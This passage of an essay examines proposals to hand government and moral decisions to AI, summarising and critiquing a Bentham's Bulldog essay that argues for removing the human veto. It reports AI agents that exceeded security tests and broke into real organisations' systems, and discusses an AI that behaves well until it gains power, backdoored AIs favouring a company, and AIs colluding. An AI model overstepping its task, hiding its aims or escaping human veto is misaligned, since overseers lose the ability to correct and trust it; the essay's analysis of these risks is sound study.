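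He didn't want one official AI in charge. If everyone can inspect its workings, people will find inputs that fool it, and if its workings are secret, nobody can verify that it is fair. Instead, anyone could enter an AI in an open competition. The AIs would answer all the questions, a human jury would examine a random sample, and the system would give most weight to the AIs that agreed most closely with the jury.

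This avoids having to write people's values down as a formula. A juror who can't say how many points a village is worth may still recognise a bad decision. The approach is similar to the survey on kidney patients, except that jurors would have time and evidence.

Random checks catch common faults more reliably than rare ones. Suppose a ministry receives 10,000 grant applications and a jury studies 100 of them, chosen at random. If an AI disagrees with the jury's standards in a tenth of all cases, the sample will almost certainly reveal it. But if someone has built an AI that behaves perfectly except in ten applications, where it favours a particular company, the sample has only about a 10 percent chance of including any of those ten. Corruption in procurement often involves a few large contracts among thousands of honest small ones. Juries should therefore check every large contract and sample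 only the rest.

### Judgement where values conflict

In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* (2025), the American security expert Bruce Schneier distinguishes decisions based on facts from those based on judgement. Whether a tumour is cancerous is a question of fact, and he would use the more accurate tool. He compares such tasks to chess, where a person working with a computer could for a while beat either one alone, until human help no longer improved the best computers' play. How many immigrants a country should admit is a question of judgement, with no single right answer. People would set the rules for such decisions, and machines might apply them and refer hard cases back to people.

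One reader replied to Schneier that once a society decides how to combine its members' values, there probably is an objectively best answer, which AI could find more easily. But deciding how to combine them is itself a large part of the problem. Suppose a machine knows exactly what every voter wants:

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Fewer immigrants | Same number | More immigrants |
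| 35% | More immigrants | Same number | Fewer immigrants |
| 25% | Same number | More immigrants | Fewer immigrants |

If the option with the most first choices wins, the country admits fewer immigrants. If the top two options go to a second round, "more" beats "fewer" by 60 percent to 40. If each option is compared with each of the others in turn, "same number" beats both. All three are reasonable ways to count votes, yet they produce different policies from the same preferences. Knowing people's values perfectly would therefore not settle which policy to choose, just as knowing all the facts about two lung patients would still leave a decision to make.

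Schneier doesn't fully explain why people should be the ones to decide it. Another reader, Keith Douglas, asked what happens if someone claims that a machine is better at ethical or political questions too.

### The case for handing over moral decisions

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, including moral ones, and that it should reflect on its values and revise them rather than preserve the values people hold today. The author, a pseudonymous blogger, wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation, which published it as a personal guest post.

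One reason for the proposal is that developers can aim for compassion and honesty when they build an AI, whereas people did not evolve to be good. Future AIs may also be far more intelligent than people, and could act in time when technology changes faster than a parliament can debate.

Bentham's Bulldog also argues that nearly every earlier society practised some form of oppression that now looks monstrous, and that it would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid it. The essay suggests our own errors may include ignoring the suffering of wild animals and, in future, of digital minds (conscious beings that run on computers). Nobody knows whether such minds are possible, but if they are, they could vastly outnumber humans.

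Some moral errors could be enormous even if everyone agreed about the facts. One example is a choice between a world of 10 billion people with excellent lives, worth 100 points each, and a world of 1,000 billion people whose lives are barely worth living, at 2 points each. Under totalism, the view that only the sum of welfare matters, the second world is twice as good, with 2,000 billion points against 1,000 billion. Under a critical-level theory, a life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of 5, the first world is worth 950 billion points and the second minus 3,000 billion. Philosophers haven't settled which view is right, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks a society that gets such questions wrong could lose almost everything of value.

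The essay argues that if people kept the decisions and used AI only as an adviser, they would ignore the advice that mattered most. People who conclude that eating meat is wrong often go on eating it, and societies tend to correct the errors they least mind correcting. The essay also argues that once machines are better than people at moral decisions, giving people a veto would be like letting a beginner overrule a chess champion's moves.

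If there are no moral truths, the AI should seek a compromise between the views people would hold after careful reflection. It would act like a parliament in which, say, totalists had half the seats and other schools had the rest. Such a parliament would also need a voting rule, and the immigration example shows how much the outcome can depend on that rule.

The essay sets six conditions for handing over most critical decisions:

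| Condition | What the AI would have to show |
|---|---|
| Alignment | No hidden aims, judging by how it acts when it could misbehave, or by study of its internal workings |
| Philosophical aptitude | An interest in moral truth, and sometimes views that people don't hold |
| No lock-in | Willingness to change its values in response to evidence |
| Coherence | Stable preferences that change only for good reasons |
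| Intelligence | Enough for each decision it takes on, and immense superiority before it takes on most of them |
| Testing | Good results in lower-stakes work, such as running a company |

Bentham's Bulldog accepts that today's AI lacks coherence, so the essay does not argue for handing anything important to Diella. Its case for the benefits also depends on guesses that a world guided by a compromise between moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of the best one, and that a world without such guidance would have less than a tenth of that. Someone who thinks ordinary politics will do reasonably well would expect to gain much less from handing decisions to AI.

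### Being right and having the right

The strongest reason not to hand government decisions to AI is that citizens have a claim to govern themselves even when they make mistakes. The philosopher David Estlund has pointed out that knowing better than other people doesn't by itself give anyone authority over them. A stranger who casts your vote exactly as you would have after long reflection has still taken your vote. A decision can be correct without being legitimate, because legitimacy depends on whether whoever made it had the right to.

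Bentham's Bulldog replies that voters already hand most decisions to representatives and that few people object to excluding children from voting. The author also finds it plausible that democracy is valuable only because of its results. The comparisons to representatives and children are weaker than they look, because voters can dismiss a representative and children can vote once they grow up. A country that could dismiss its AI would keep more self-government, but also the human veto that Bentham's Bulldog wants to remove.

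The essay's better reply is that government decisions affect people who have no vote. A patient who refuses an operation mainly risks his own life, so his right to be wrong is strong, but an electorate that pollutes a river or starts an unjust war harms others. If digital minds existed in great numbers, a government elected only by humans would rule over far more beings than it represents. This weakens human voters' claim to decide everything, but it doesn't show that an AI should decide instead, since those who have no vote now could receive one.

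The essay suggests giving AIs political rights as one way of handing government decisions over to them. If a country with 10 million voters gave the vote to a billion AIs, humans would hold about 1 percent of the votes. Nobody can yet test whether the AIs are conscious. If they were, excluding them could be a terrible injustice, but if they weren't, the votes would in effect belong to whoever could afford to run the most copies.

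The essay proposes a compromise for people who fear that an AI's conclusions would be alien to them. Humans would control the solar system, and AI would decide what happens in the rest of space. Most people care little about distant galaxies, so they would give up little that matters to them. But humans would still make most ordinary government decisions, such as those about roads and immigration.

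### Checking a machine's values

Bentham's Bulldog agrees that nobody should hand power to a machine whose values they can't verify. Bentham's Bulldog expects techniques to improve, and thinks that within 500 years humanity will either be dead or know whether it has solved the problem.

That may be too optimistic. Engineers could test the F-16's ground-avoidance system by repeating the emergency and checking whether the aircraft cleared the mountain. But an AI that wanted power for its own purposes would have a strong reason to behave well until it gained that power, so a century of good behaviour under human control might not show how it would act without that control. The essay therefore also looks to methods that examine an AI's internal workings, which could in principle detect an aim that its behaviour doesn't show.

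Verifying the AI's moral reasoning is harder still. The essay proposes an AI that sometimes disagrees with people, who would then have to tell whether it had found a truth or made a mistake. Asking philosophers to rate its reasoning would help, though they disagree about many of the same questions. One defence of the idea is that people often trust experts whose conclusions they can't fully check. They examine the parts of the argument they can follow and look at the expert's record on questions that have since been settled. Ethics has few settled questions, so these checks would justify less confidence there than in medicine or chess.

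In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had gone beyond the security tests they were given and broken into the computer systems of real organisations. This shows that an agent given a narrow task may still act outside it. A tender system told to find the cheapest honest bidder might take steps that no official had considered, so officials need to limit what it can access as well as what they ask it to do.

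The incidents don't show how often agents exceed their tasks in ordinary office work, because the tests involved hacking to begin with, and in some of them people had mistakenly left real systems within reach. They also don't show that the agents wanted power or had bad moral values, since an agent can cause serious harm by pursuing its task too single-mindedly. Future systems may be better, but companies that can't yet keep an agent inside a test are some way from meeting the essay's condition on alignment.

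### Who controls the machine

If an AI governed a country, whoever controlled the AI would govern the country too. Diella is a small example. A state agency built it and the prime minister is responsible for it, and both can have interests of their own, although its supporters presented it as having no personal interests.

Even a dictator needs the cooperation of soldiers, tax collectors and clerks, some of whom may refuse an order to shoot protesters or falsify election results. If AI did all this work, a ruler who controlled it would no longer need their cooperation. Developers could build the AI to refuse such orders, but someone would have to decide which orders it may refuse. Anthropic and the Pentagon have already gone to court over a narrower version of that question.

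Bentham's Bulldog suggests an international project to build the governing AI, or a rule that AIs from several rival companies must agree before a plan goes ahead, with investigators checking that they don't collude. Requiring agreement is a sensible precaution, but its value depends on how different the AIs are. Suppose each of three AIs supports a disastrous plan 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will support it 0.1 percent of the time. If half of each AI's errors come from something they share, such as similar training data, all three will support it about 5 percent of the time, or fifty times as often.

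### Whether people could change their minds

Handing power to AI might be impossible to undo. Bentham's Bulldog answers that leaving power with people can be irreversible too, because people have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. The essay recommends a legal process for humans to take back control, and training that makes AIs cautious about permanent decisions.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that handing government decisions to AI today has a 90 percent chance of gaining 100 points and a 10 percent chance of losing 1,000, and cannot be reversed. The expected result is a loss of 10 points. If ten more years of testing meant losing 5 points but showed whether the system was good, people would hand over only to a good one, and the expected gain would be 85 points. The expected gain would also be 85 points if people handed over today but could reverse the decision after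 losing only 50 points. Testing and reversibility are therefore both very valuable in this example, even though the AI is probably good.

But the calculation changes if waiting is dangerous. If people had a 10 percent chance of making a permanent mistake during those ten years that also lost 1,000 points, waiting would have an expected loss of 23.5 points, and handing over at once would be better. The disagreement is therefore partly about how likely people are to make such a mistake soon, which nobody can estimate well.

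The essay also plays down a difference between the two risks, which is that people who keep power can hand it over later, but people who have given it up need the AI's cooperation to get it back. A constitution might require the AI to cooperate, but a constitution works because people have the means to enforce it. After a few generations without practice, people might also have lost the skill of governing, as Bainbridge's plant operators lost their own skills.

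People could lose their influence over government without ever deciding to give it up. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues called this "gradual disempowerment". Governments listen to citizens partly because they need their taxes, their work and their willingness to fight. If AI supplied most of the work and the income, governments could ignore citizens with few consequences, even in countries that still held elections. Each step might look reasonable, since a ministry that let software decide its tenders would save money and a rival that didn't would fall behind.

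Bentham's Bulldog thinks AI will probably make most important decisions anyway, because it will be so much more capable, and that people should focus on making it wise. The essay compares this to each generation eventually handing over to the next, whose values will differ from its own. If that prediction is right, shaping the AI is better than letting profit-seeking companies take over by default. However, the law can override competitive pressure. Many countries still require juries of ordinary citizens, although a panel of experts would be quicker. The comparison with generations is also imperfect, because parents have usually had about twenty years to bring up their children before leaving the world to them.
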